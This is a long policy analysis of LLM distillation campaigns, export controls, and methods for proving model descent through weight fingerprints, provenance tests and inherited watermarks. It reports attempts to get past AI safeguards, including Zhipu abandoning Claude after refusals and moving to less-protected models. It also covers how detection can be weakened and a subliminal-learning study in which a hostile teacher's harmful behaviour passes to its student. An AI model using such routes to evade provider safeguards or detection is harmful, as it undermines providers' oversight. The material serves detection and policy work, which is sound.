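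In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, its response to the February report, the newsletter Interconnects treated the size of the benefit as the central open question. It pointed out that some prominent early research on reasoning models had built on Google's Gemini, so Chinese developers are not the only ones who learn from competitors' models.

Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for instance, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training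 material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer said the attraction was being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

These documents show that the practice is widespread, but they provide little evidence about the gap at the frontier. The projects Reuters describes are small, and the researchers published them openly. Even if each of the 10,750 examples were as long as one of C's answers, they would total 86 million tokens, under a tenth of the billion-token limit proposed above for S. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but do not tell companies to distil American models. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work.

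Anthropic's argument about chips has a weak point. It maintains that extraction at scale also requires advanced chips, so that limits on chips restrict distillation too. Training on the answers needs surprisingly few. If all of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were as long as C's, they would contain about 1.2×10^12 tokens. One pass through them with Qwen3.5-397B, the model behind Thomson, would take

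6 × 1.7×10^10 active parameters × 1.2×10^12 tokens ≈ 1.2×10^23 FLOP

At the speeds used earlier for C, 750 H100s could do that in two to five days. Alibaba is unlikely to have used every exchange, so the real figure is probably lower. Chips matter far more for training the base model and for the reinforcement learning that may follow. By this calculation, the largest known campaign was also only just above Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, so an inspector measuring computation would barely have noticed it.

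### Blocked answers and blocked chips

If distillation explained most of China's progress, the defences introduced in 2026 should have slowed that progress noticeably. There are early signs of a slowdown, but new chip restrictions arrived at almost the same time and could also explain it.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a report based on unnamed sources, helps separate the effects of distillation safeguards from those of the chip rule. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November and had not done so by the 26th. One source attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The chip rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can't have caused much of that delay. It could delay the release further, from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

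The delay Moonshot expects depends only on its access to chips. The company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German summary of the reporting, adds that Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were crucial to the development of Kimi K3.

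When OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it began distilling models from Google and Meta, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design makes GLM-5.4 perform like models three or four times its size. If that is right, some of the progress comes from engineering rather than distillation.

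Blocked distillation seems to have delayed one model by at least a few weeks, while the loss of foreign chips might delay another company's models by six months or more. Both claims come from insiders, and the second is a forecast. They fit Toner's view better than the American official's. But the strongest defences were only a few months old, and GLM-5.5 may have been designed around data that Z.ai had already collected, so the releases of 2027 will be a better test.

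### The American response

The White House science office issued a memorandum on distillation in April 2026. In July, Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at talks in Chengdu. According to AsiaOne, the US officials warned that some ways of collecting American models' output could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against real theft, but they made no concrete commitments. In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of aggressive, targeted distillation on an industrial scale.

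The two sides therefore disagreed more about the facts than about the principle. A warning about some activities does not cover ordinary distillation, and Anthropic makes much the same distinction. It calls distillation a legitimate training method and defines the illicit kind as covert, industrial in scale and unauthorised.

The legal basis for calling the campaigns theft is uncertain. AsiaOne notes that distillation is not illegal, and the American companies treated it as a breach of their terms. Toner thought a developer who used distillation to recreate a competitor's training data might be acquiring trade secrets by improper means, a narrower claim than theft of a model.

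Toner advised Congress against measures aimed only at distillation, because they could make American products harder to sell or draw staff away from watching for worse threats such as cyberattacks. She preferred steps that help against several threats at once. For example, company lawyers were advising AI companies to limit what they share, so the Justice Department could make clear that the companies may cooperate on defence without breaking competition law. Investigators could also find out whether the Chinese laboratories coordinate their campaigns and whether their government helps.

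The chip rule of 19 November does not depend on any of these distinctions. According to KIberblick, it requires an export licence for American chips going to a foreign data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. A rule like this would affect B, which needs 14,000 H100s, wherever it rented them, but would not affect C, which needs 16.

### Selling access to S

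The consortium could recognise a campaign like Alibaba's but might not stop it in time. Anthropic had published its detection methods in February and written to the senators in June, yet it attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. At the peak rate, C could collect its 2 million answers in 16 hours. A distiller banned after two hours at that rate would still have 250,000 answers, which at C's average length would contain 2 billion tokens, twice the proposed limit.

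Limits on new customers would therefore protect S better than investigations afterwards. A simple cap on tokens would restrict legitimate customers, though. A hospital that uses S to write 10,000 letters a day, at 2,000 tokens each, would reach a billion tokens in 50 days without training anything. The consortium would have to ask large customers what they do with the answers and check the identity of anyone who wants to buy in bulk. Its members could require this by law, and could make resellers keep records of who their customers are.

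As a single provider, the consortium would also have an advantage over Anthropic, because nobody else would be selling a model as good as S for distillers to switch to. Anthropic describes how Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which it considered less well protected. The obvious alternatives to S would be older versions of it, which the consortium should protect as well as the newest or withdraw, and R, whose use it cannot monitor at all. Making R lag further behind S would reduce what a distiller gains by switching, but would also make R less useful to everyone else.

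Zhipu's failure with Fable also suggests that safeguards against misuse give some protection against distillation, since a student cannot learn much about hacking from refusals. But Anthropic found in its experiments that students can still gain dangerous abilities in biology and hacking when the collected exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning carries over. A regulator testing C's student should therefore also test subjects C didn't ask about. Anthropic saw no attempts against its Mythos models, which are not on general sale, so limiting S's most sensitive abilities to vetted customers might protect them better.

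DeepSeek's use of Claude to mark answers exposes a gap in the billion-token rule, because marking an answer takes very few tokens. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model involved just over 5 million attempts at problems. If S marked every attempt in 10 tokens, it would write about 50 million tokens, a twentieth of the limit, while shaping the student's entire training. The rule should therefore also limit the number of answers S marks for somebody else's training run, perhaps to a million. This added limit would not cover customers who use S as Alibaba used Claude, to write training software and develop new model designs. The consortium would have to decide separately whether to sell help with AI research.

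All of this requires somebody at the consortium to read customers' traffic, which may be the hardest part for member governments to accept. While looking for distillation, Anthropic found that the requests DeepSeek forwarded to Claude included the plans of a Chinese technology company's main AI programme and working passwords for a Russian government database. A consortium with customers worldwide would constantly come across such material, and some of its staff would have loyalties to rival countries. It could use software to count tokens and search for patterns, and let people open the text only when officials from at least two members agree.

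## Pangu and Qwen: testing whether one model descends from another

On 4 July 2025, an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch. The group had no access to Huawei's training records, so it looked for evidence in the published weights. An inspector who suspects a company of building on R would also start with the published weights, because few companies leave the original model's name in their product the way Cursor did.

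Huawei had published Pangu on 30 June, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Pangu is a mixture of experts, a model divided into many sub-networks of which each token uses only a few, and it has 72 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-14B is an ordinary, undivided model with 14 billion. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, argued that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, which means using an ordinary model's weights to start a mixture of experts and then training it further. (This is the group's paper. It lists six names, but later accounts treat the group as anonymous.)

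The argument relies on a fingerprint, a measurable feature of a model that persists in models descended from it. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer has an attention part, which uses four tables of weights to relate every token to the ones before it. For each table in each layer, the group calculated the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the weights are spread. This gave four curves per model, with one point per layer. The group rescaled the curves so that only their shape mattered, stretched the shorter curve if one model had fewer layers, and calculated the correlation between the two models' curves. A correlation of 1 means two curves rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they show no such relation.

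The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, which average 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also stayed similar between models and their known parents, including for a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from one of its small models.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). zhangxinyue (2025) reported that the accusers had also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's code that named the Qwen team. Huawei answered that some of the code follows standard open-source practice and that the company had licensed and marked it properly, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism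 claims*. Borrowed code is weak evidence that one model descends from another, since a developer can use someone else's code to train an entirely new model.

Models may correlate highly without sharing any weights. If the spread of the weights tends to rise with depth in most models, their curves will correlate regardless of origin. Within the Qwen family, correlations ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to natural variation among models with similar training methods. If similar methods can produce 0.9, then Pangu's 0.927 is much less striking. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), which compares several fingerprints, uses 0.8 as its cut-off for calling two models related, and both Pangu's score and those of the closest Qwen pairs would pass it. In the group's favour, Pangu also resembled Qwen2.5-14B outside the attention parts, where another model from the Qwen family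 differed substantially from Qwen2.5-14B.

The correlation is reason to suspect that Pangu descends from Qwen, but it doesn't prove it. The analysis has disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survives. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) notes that the dispute played out in the international press and that no neutral party could rerun the numbers. Early checkpoints from Huawei's training run might have settled the question, because a model trained from scratch begins with random weights.

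### What a sound test needs

An inspector should assume that the two models' developers trained them independently unless the evidence would be very unlikely under that assumption. Statisticians call this assumption the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. An inspector who makes an accusation whenever the p-value is below 0.01 will wrongly accuse about one in 100 independent pairs.

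The 0.927 is not a p-value and is hard to convert into one. Twelve models make only 66 pairs. Even if none of those pairs had produced a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 4 per cent.

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how many models the inspector checks. Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. Checking them all against R at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent could produce 29,000 false accusations. At a rate of one in 100 million, there would probably be none.

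The result also has to hold after ordinary fine-tuning, because almost everyone who builds on R will change its weights. For B, it has to hold after a very large amount of further training.

### Comparing two models unit by unit

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to compute exact p-values from two models' weights. The null hypothesis is that the models started from separate sets of random weights, so two models that did so count as independent even if they were trained on identical data.

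The method relies on the arbitrary order of a layer's hidden units, each of which calculates one of the layer's internal values. Swapping unit 1 and unit 500, along with all their weights, would leave the model's answers unchanged. Unit 1 of one model is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 1 of an independently trained model than to resemble any of that model's other units. Fine-tuning changes the weights a little but leaves each unit in its place, so a fine-tuned model's unit 1 still resembles its parent's.

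The simplest version of the test has three steps:

1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, comparing each unit with the one in the same position.
2. Shuffle one model's units at random and measure again, 99 times in all.
3. Count the shuffled copies that are at least as similar to the other model as the original was.

p-value = (1 + count) / (99 + 1)

If no shuffled copy comes as close as the original, the p-value is 0.01, the lowest that 99 shuffles can give. Getting a p-value of one in 100 million this way would take about 100 million shuffles.

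A faster version pairs each unit of one model with its best match in the other, using every unit once. It then checks whether the paired units hold the same positions:

r = 1 − 6 × Σ d² / (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position between two paired units. With five units, a perfect match gives r = 1. If units 1 to 5 pair with units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 26 and r is −0.3. Five units would line up perfectly by luck once in 120 tries, but real layers have thousands of units, so a perfect match by luck is far less likely. Since the distribution of r under random pairing is known, the test can convert each layer's r directly into a p-value and then combine the results.

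Zhu and colleagues tried the method on 21 public models with the same design as the 7-billion-parameter Llama. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related. The faster version gave every related pair a p-value below 10^-307, about the smallest number the software could represent. When they compared Llama 2 with four independent models, the p-values were between 0.16 and 0.88, as expected from chance.

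One of the related models, Llemma, was Llama 2 trained on a further 750 billion tokens, or 37.5 per cent of Llama 2's own training. That is close to the 40 per cent B plans to add to R. The test also connected Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter version.

To check whether the tests would wrongly label independently trained models as related, the team trained two models on the same data with the same method but different random starting weights and data order. The tests produced no such false alarms at any of four checkpoints, the last after 18 billion tokens. This strongly supports the method, because similar training might have caused a false alarm in the Pangu analysis.

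The exact p-values require both models to have the same design, and Pangu and Qwen have different ones. For such cases, the team developed a version of the test that matches the two models' units twice, each time using a different set of internal values. If the models are related, the two matchings agree. This version does not guarantee its false-alarm rate, but its results on 141 pairs of independent models looked much like proper p-values. It also identified which layers Meta had kept when it cut an 8-billion-parameter Llama model down to 3 billion. A test like this would be a much better way to examine Pangu than comparing the spread of its weights.

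A positive result shows that a model is related to R, but not whether it is a fine-tuned copy of R or a copy of another developer's version. To enforce a limit on the training added to R, the consortium would still need records of which developer did which training.

### Tests that need only a model's answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) proposes a test for cases where a company offers its model through an API but withholds the weights. The tester sends the same short random prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and a group of unrelated control models, and compares only the first token of each answer. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control model, the test classifies the suspect as a descendant.

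Suppose A's model gives the same token as R on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts, and the same token as the closest control model on 1,350. The test measures the difference between the two shares of agreement, 0.50 and 0.45, in units of its expected random variation:

z = (0.50 − 0.45) / √(2 × 0.475 × 0.525 / 3,000) ≈ 3.9

The 0.475 is the average of the two shares, and 0.525 is one minus that average. A gap this large would arise by chance about once in 20,000 tries. With only 300 prompts, the same shares would give a z of 1.2, which would arise by chance about once in nine tries. The full test also uses a stricter threshold when there are several control models, since each comparison adds another chance of a false positive.

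Nikolić and colleagues tested over 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 per cent of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of those that existed. The team got similar accuracy with 500 prompts by choosing ones on which models tend to disagree. When the team named a suspected parent in advance, as an inspector asking about R would, almost every reported relationship was real.

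The test's accuracy depends heavily on the control models. With only four controls chosen at random, about half the relationships it reported were real in a set of general-purpose models, and fewer than one in ten were real in a more varied set. An inspector examining A's model would need other medical models as controls, since two hospital models may agree just because they do the same job.

More prompts also made some results worse, because the test then detected smaller similarities, some of which had causes other than descent. The p-value measures whether the suspect resembles R more than it resembles the control models, and an independently trained suspect can pass that test if its training data was similar enough to R's.

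*Stemma* (2026) describes another test that needs only text from the suspect model, plus the source model's next-token scores, which the consortium has for R. Both methods assume that the developer has not tried to evade them, and deliberate concealment weakens some tests of descent.

### Traces of the training order

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of similar data by using the order of a model's training text. Developers normally shuffle this text at random, and models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If a suspect model predicts R's later training passages better than R's earlier ones, it probably inherited that pattern from R. An independently trained model should not show the pattern, even if it learned from exactly the same passages, because they would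 have been shuffled differently.

To run the test, the inspector needs R's training passages in their original order, and an estimate of how probable the suspect model finds each one. The estimate can come from the suspect's answers if the API hides its probabilities. The inspector then calculates the correlation between probability and position in the training order. It is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. As a rough guide:

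z ≈ correlation × √(number of passages)

If the correlation is 0.01, reaching a p-value of one in 100 million takes about 315,000 passages, or 20 million tokens at 64 tokens per passage. Subtracting the probabilities that an unrelated model gives to the same passages removes much of the noise and can cut the number of queries by a factor of ten.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned models, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. They used about 100,000 tokens of queries for Pythia models and 5 million for OLMo models. The p-value was around one in 100 million or lower in all but six cases. Three of the clearest failures were small models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their general ability to predict text. The test also revealed that one Pythia model's documentation apparently named the wrong version of the training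 data.

The traces can last through a lot of further training. A test using 64 million tokens of queries could still detect the order of an OLMo model's first pass through the data after another 544 billion tokens of training (p < 10^-10). For another OLMo model, which had trained for a further 2.3 trillion tokens, a test using 256 million tokens of queries gave p < 10^-4. This is encouraging for a case like B, but the later training in these experiments used the same collection of text, and B would probably use something quite different.

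Inspectors can sometimes test for descent using a few hundred tokens of the suspect model's text, without querying the model. They retrain copies of the original model on its last training data in a different order, then check whether the text fits the original better than the copies. Repeating the last 1 per cent of R's training would take 3×10^24 FLOP per copy, three times the limit above which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether. Only the consortium could run this test, and it would be less likely to detect descent if the suspect's developer had done much further training.

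The consortium may not want to show inspectors all of R's training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles. An outside expert could then check an accusation against a member's company without relying on the consortium's word.

### Fingerprints compared in 2026

Bin Adil and Aamir built a public tool that combines four kinds of weight fingerprint. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it reads a few hundred megabytes of the roughly 15-gigabyte file and takes about two minutes. It identified the right parent for all 13 models they tested with documented parents, and it raised no false alarms on 107 difficult unrelated pairs. True relationships scored at least 0.94, while unrelated pairs scored no higher than 0.66.

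This is a good result, but the sample is small. With zero errors in 107 pairs, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3 per cent, which is too high for scanning millions of models. The tool also failed to match SOLAR, a known descendant whose developers had expanded it from 32 layers to 48. Its verdicts are deliberately cautious. It reports doubtful cases as unresolved, and its strongest finding is that a model's weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another's.

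Some developers combine several models by averaging their weights, and the tool can often estimate each model's share. One published model blended three others in shares of 36, 34 and 30 per cent, and the tool estimated 37, 35 and 29. The consortium could use this to estimate how much of R went into a blend, as long as it could guess which other models were used.

Other work from 2026 shows that raw similarity scores can easily mislead. One popular fingerprint compares two models' internal responses to the same inputs. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) calculates that with 200 inputs, a common choice, unrelated responses can score as high as 0.976 out of 1. A statistical correction fixes most of this problem. *TokenPrint* (2026) found that the kind of model pair with the highest average similarity shared no weights. The models apparently scored as similar because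 they had learned from identical data. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, which started from Qwen2.5 weights, scored 0.57 to 0.58 against Qwen2.5 models, barely above the 0.51 for two separately trained Pythia models.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a relationship between models. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes LeafBench, a collection of 149 models and configurations that includes distillation among the ways of developing a model further. But Zhu and colleagues treat a distilled student as independent of its teacher. A consortium that wrote a fingerprint test into its rules would have to specify which definition it used.

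*DistDNA* (2026) warns that similar answers alone cannot establish that a developer copied weights or broke a licence, and that a false match is especially likely when the true parent is missing from the reference collection. It recommends backing up a match with documents or evidence from the weights, and giving the accused developer a way to contest the finding.

### Which developers an inspector could identify

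| Developer | With access to the weights | With answers only |
|---|---|---|
| A | Descent from R, almost certainly | Descent from R, probably, with 500 to 3,000 prompts |
| B | Descent from R, very probably | Descent from R, perhaps, with R's training order and many millions of tokens |
| C | Descent from the open model, no link to S | At best the same, less reliably |

A is the easiest case, because 10^21 FLOP of fine-tuning would barely change R's weights. The inspector could run the test on the hospital's own machines, so a model trained on patient records would not have to leave the building.

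B had about as much extra training as Llemma, so comparing the weights should still work. But the Llemma evidence comes from a much smaller model and from ordinary training on text. If B relied mainly on reinforcement learning, or rebuilt R into a different design, the inspector could be less confident in the result. The consortium should therefore have a right to examine the weights of any model it suspects of descending from R, since the model's answers alone may not be enough for a case this serious.

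These tests would not distinguish A from B, however, because they show that both models descend from R but not whether the developer added 10^21 or 10^26 FLOP. The inspector would have to learn that from training records or from the size of the developer's computing facilities.

C's student shares no weights with S, so a weight test that found no relationship between them would be correct, however many answers C collected. The same would be true if C had used R as the teacher. The test would link the student only to the open model C started from, which C has no reason to hide. To connect C to S, an inspector would have to look for signs that the student was trained on S's answers.

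## Watermarks and other traces that a teacher leaves in its student

Any trace of S in C's student must show in the student's wording. The consortium could plant such a trace by watermarking everything S writes, because watermarks can pass from a teacher to its students. A watermark is a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but a test can recognise. In August 2026, Anthropic announced one for future Claude models to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated text.

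### How a watermark works

One common kind of watermark uses a secret key to favour certain tokens. Before the model writes each token, a function uses the key and the last few tokens to pick a "green list", for example a quarter of the vocabulary. The model then adds a bonus to the score of every green token. The list changes with the preceding tokens, so the model doesn't favour any one word throughout, and the pattern is very hard to see without the key.

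Anyone who has the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. A text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 by chance. Suppose it contains 80:

z = (80 − 50) / √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.9

Unmarked text would contain 80 or more green tokens only about twice in a million tries, so the p-value is about 2×10^-6.

The bonus can make answers worse. In the earlier example, the teacher's scores were 5 for "Canberra" and 3 for "Sydney". If only "Sydney", the wrong answer, is on the green list, a bonus of 3 raises its score to 6 and its probability from 12 to 73 per cent.

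Newer watermarks avoid this by leaving the probabilities unchanged. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude's mark changes only the source of the random numbers that decide between words such as "overcast" and "grey", which now come from the key and the preceding words.

A related method, Gumbel-max sampling, works in much the same way. The key and the preceding tokens give every candidate token a number R between 0 and 1, and the model picks the token with the highest value of

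R^(1/p)

where p is the token's probability. If R is 0.5 for "Canberra" and 0.9 for "Sydney", the values are about 0.45 and 0.42, so the model writes "Canberra". Over many different contexts, each token still appears as often as its probability implies. To detect the mark, an inspector checks whether the tokens in a text have unusually high values of R.

Anthropic reports that the watermark did not affect the quality of Claude's text in internal tests. Watermarking depends on having several suitable words to choose from, so the mark is sparse in code and factual passages, where often only one word is right.

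### How a student inherits the mark

By 2022, researchers were planting patterns in models' answers to catch imitators. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that ordinary watermarks, meant for recognising AI text, can also catch imitators, and they developed tests with reliable p-values. (Earlier work on images used "radioactive" to describe training data that leaves a detectable trace in a model.) They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with a green-list watermark. They then fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures of marked and unmarked text.

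A watermark makes certain tokens, called green tokens, follow a given pair of tokens more often than usual. Training on watermarked text makes them more likely in the student's output too. The effect is faint, so an inspector needs far more text than for an ordinary watermark check. If 25.5 per cent of a student's tokens are green, where chance would give 25, a sample of 200 tokens contains only one extra green token, which is indistinguishable from chance, but a sample of 600,000 contains 3,000 extra, about 8.9 standard deviations above the number expected by chance.

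The student learns the watermark's bias only for word sequences like those in its training data, so the inspector has to test the student on such sequences. With access to the weights, the inspector can feed watermarked text from the teacher into the student and check which token the student predicts next at each point. Without the weights, the inspector prompts the student and counts only the tokens that follow sequences common in the teacher's text.

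Repetition can cause false positives in the test. A student that repeats one green phrase a thousand times provides only one piece of evidence, and a student may copy green tokens from the prompt. When the team left out some of its safeguards against these problems, a model that had never been trained on watermarked text got an average p-value below 10^-30 in the test without access to weights. With the safeguards, such models did not get unusually low p-values.

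The table shows how strong the evidence was when only a small share of the student's fine-tuning data carried the mark.

| What the inspector has | Marked share of the data | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The student's weights and the teacher's answers it trained on | 1% | Below 10^-30 |
| The student's answers and the teacher's answers it trained on | 1% | Below 10^-10 |
| The student's weights only | 5% | Below 10^-5 |
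| The student's weights only | 10% | Below 10^-10 |
| The student's answers only | 10% | Below 10^-5 |

The inspector also has the watermark key in every case. Knowing which answers the student trained on makes detection much easier, and a consortium that kept S's logs might have that information.

The student learned about as well from watermarked text as from unmarked text. It averaged 15.8 per cent on four tests after training on unmarked data and 15.7 per cent after training on fully watermarked data, though its score on the programming test fell from 12.8 to 9.8. Newer watermarks also seem to have little effect on learning. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested three of them, including SynthID, the type Claude uses. All three carried over to a student trained on written reasoning. The student trained on SynthID-marked text solved 75.2 per cent of a set of school maths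 problems, compared with 75.5 per cent for one trained on unmarked text.

### Whether the mark lasts

A developer may train a student further after distillation. In the 2024 experiment, a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text weakened the evidence from a p-value of about 10^-15 to about 10^-8. The evidence was still strong, but the inspector had access to the student's weights.

A test that uses only the student's answers is more fragile, but Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) at Meta developed a better version in *Watermark Basins*. They calculate how the weights of a small, unrelated model would have to change for it to write like the suspect. They do the same for text the teacher wrote with the real key and with 999 decoy keys, then remove whatever ordinary models have in common from these changes. If the suspect's change matches the real key's better than it matches any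 decoy's, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

The team tried this on 1,200 students with up to 8.2 billion parameters, each trained on marked maths reasoning. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the test detected 79 per cent of them when the mark depended on one preceding token and 45 per cent when it depended on three. The 2024 test detected 29 and 1.3 per cent respectively. With the three-token mark, the new test did no better than chance when 10 per cent or less of the training text was marked, but detected over 90 per cent of students once 75 per cent was marked. All of C's training text came from S, so C is at the end of this range where detection is easiest.

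Reinforcement learning left the trace largely intact, but further training on unmarked reasoning cut the detection rate to about 1 or 2 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, which is roughly chance. The trace was still in the weights, and an inspector who had the weights and the original training text could identify between 82 and 97 per cent of the same students. Some ways of processing the teacher's text before training also weaken the traces an inspector can find in the student's answers.

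The subject of the questions matters too. When Chang and colleagues asked students distilled on maths about programming or everyday topics, the test almost never detected the distillation at the same false-alarm rate. The consortium should therefore test C's student on the subjects C asked S about. A negative result doesn't clear a developer, especially if the inspector has seen only the student's answers.

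### Marks designed for students

Ordinary watermarks are designed to identify text, and students inherit them only as a side effect. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) presents a watermark designed for students to inherit. As the teacher writes, a small model standing in for the unknown student estimates which tokens would most increase the student's later use of green tokens, and the teacher favours those. At equal teacher accuracy on school maths, testing the student for the new watermark gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary green list.

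That is an improvement, but 0.01 is much too weak to support an accusation, and stronger marks make the teacher's answers worse. In one experiment, the marked teacher solved only 52 per cent of the maths problems. The team expects providers to use the mark only on requests that look like extraction. If the consortium wrongly suspected a hospital of extraction, the hospital would get worse answers.

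Text watermarks also miss a developer who uses S only to grade a student's attempts, as DeepSeek did with Claude, because the student never trains on S's text. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the watermark in the grades instead. Its grader is secretly built to reward certain harmless habits, such as one of two equally good ways to program a solution. It raises an acceptable answer's grade by 5 per cent of the scale if the answer shows the chosen habit and lowers it by the same amount if the answer shows the alternative. A student trained on these grades gradually adopts the chosen habits.

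The test detected all eight watermarked students and flagged none of 40 unrelated models, though with so few controls the true false-alarm rate could still be about 7 per cent. The watermark hardly reduced the students' ability. But it can reverse the order of two answers whose true grades differ by less than 10 per cent of the scale, which matters to a customer who uses S to grade examinations. The consortium could reserve the method for customers who buy grades in bulk for training, and tell those customers about it.

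R needs a different kind of watermark, because anyone who downloads R controls how it picks tokens and can leave out a watermark added at that step. *MarkTune* (2025) builds the mark into the model's weights instead. A Llama 2 student trained to match a marked teacher's probabilities inherited much of the mark, but teacher and student had the same design. Making a mark that survives all further training remains an open problem, so the consortium shouldn't count on a watermark to reveal who used R as a teacher.

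### Evidence without a planted mark

If S's answers carried no watermark, the consortium would have to look for accidental traces. A model sometimes gives the name of another company's model when asked for its own, or overuses the same phrases as that model. This is a reason to investigate, but the model may have picked these up from AI text on the web, as DeepSeek's base model could have done from OpenAI's answers. This evidence becomes weaker as more AI text appears on the web.

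Classifiers can identify a student's teacher somewhat better than a reader can by impression. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 students on the output of five larger models and tried to identify each student's teacher. Simple similarity between texts was almost useless. Classifiers that used patterns of grammar, such as a particular sequence of adjectives, nouns and verbs, were right 51 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

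Even at 71 per cent accuracy, the classifier is wrong nearly three times in ten. It always picks one of the five models, so it will pick the wrong teacher if the real one was a sixth model or a person. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that teachers trained on the same data may leave the same traces.

An earlier version of the student helps much more. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, measure how much better the student has become at predicting each possible teacher's answers:

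score = earlier model's loss − student's loss

Suppose the student's loss fell from 1.10 to 0.80 on S's answers and from 0.90 to 0.75 on a rival model's answers. The student still predicts the rival's answers better, perhaps because they are simpler, but it has improved twice as much on S's, so the score points to S as the teacher.

In controlled tests with four possible teachers, the student's loss alone identified the right one in 0 to 29 per cent of cases, which is about as good as guessing or worse. The comparison with an earlier model identified the right teacher for all 19 students. This method suits the case against C unusually well because C started from a public model. Tests on the weights could identify that model, and the inspector could then use it as the earlier model in the comparison.

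The method still falls short of proof. Rawat and colleagues mainly tested students that had a single teacher in their last stage of training. They also struggled to find uncontaminated models to test, because most leading models may already have learned from one another. The inspector needs the probability the student assigns to each token. The method might also confuse S with R, because the consortium made both and probably trained them on similar data.

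### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire habits from data unrelated to those habits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain number sequence and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

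A more worrying version of the experiment used a teacher that had become hostile to people after training on insecure code. The team also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. The student still gave hostile or harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of open-ended questions, compared with none before training and under 1 per cent for students of harmless teachers.

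The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. The team argues that models with the same starting weights respond to training in similar ways, so copying any of the teacher's output, even numbers, tends to pull the student's weights towards the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. If that is right, the effect may be less of a danger for developers who retrain the whole model.

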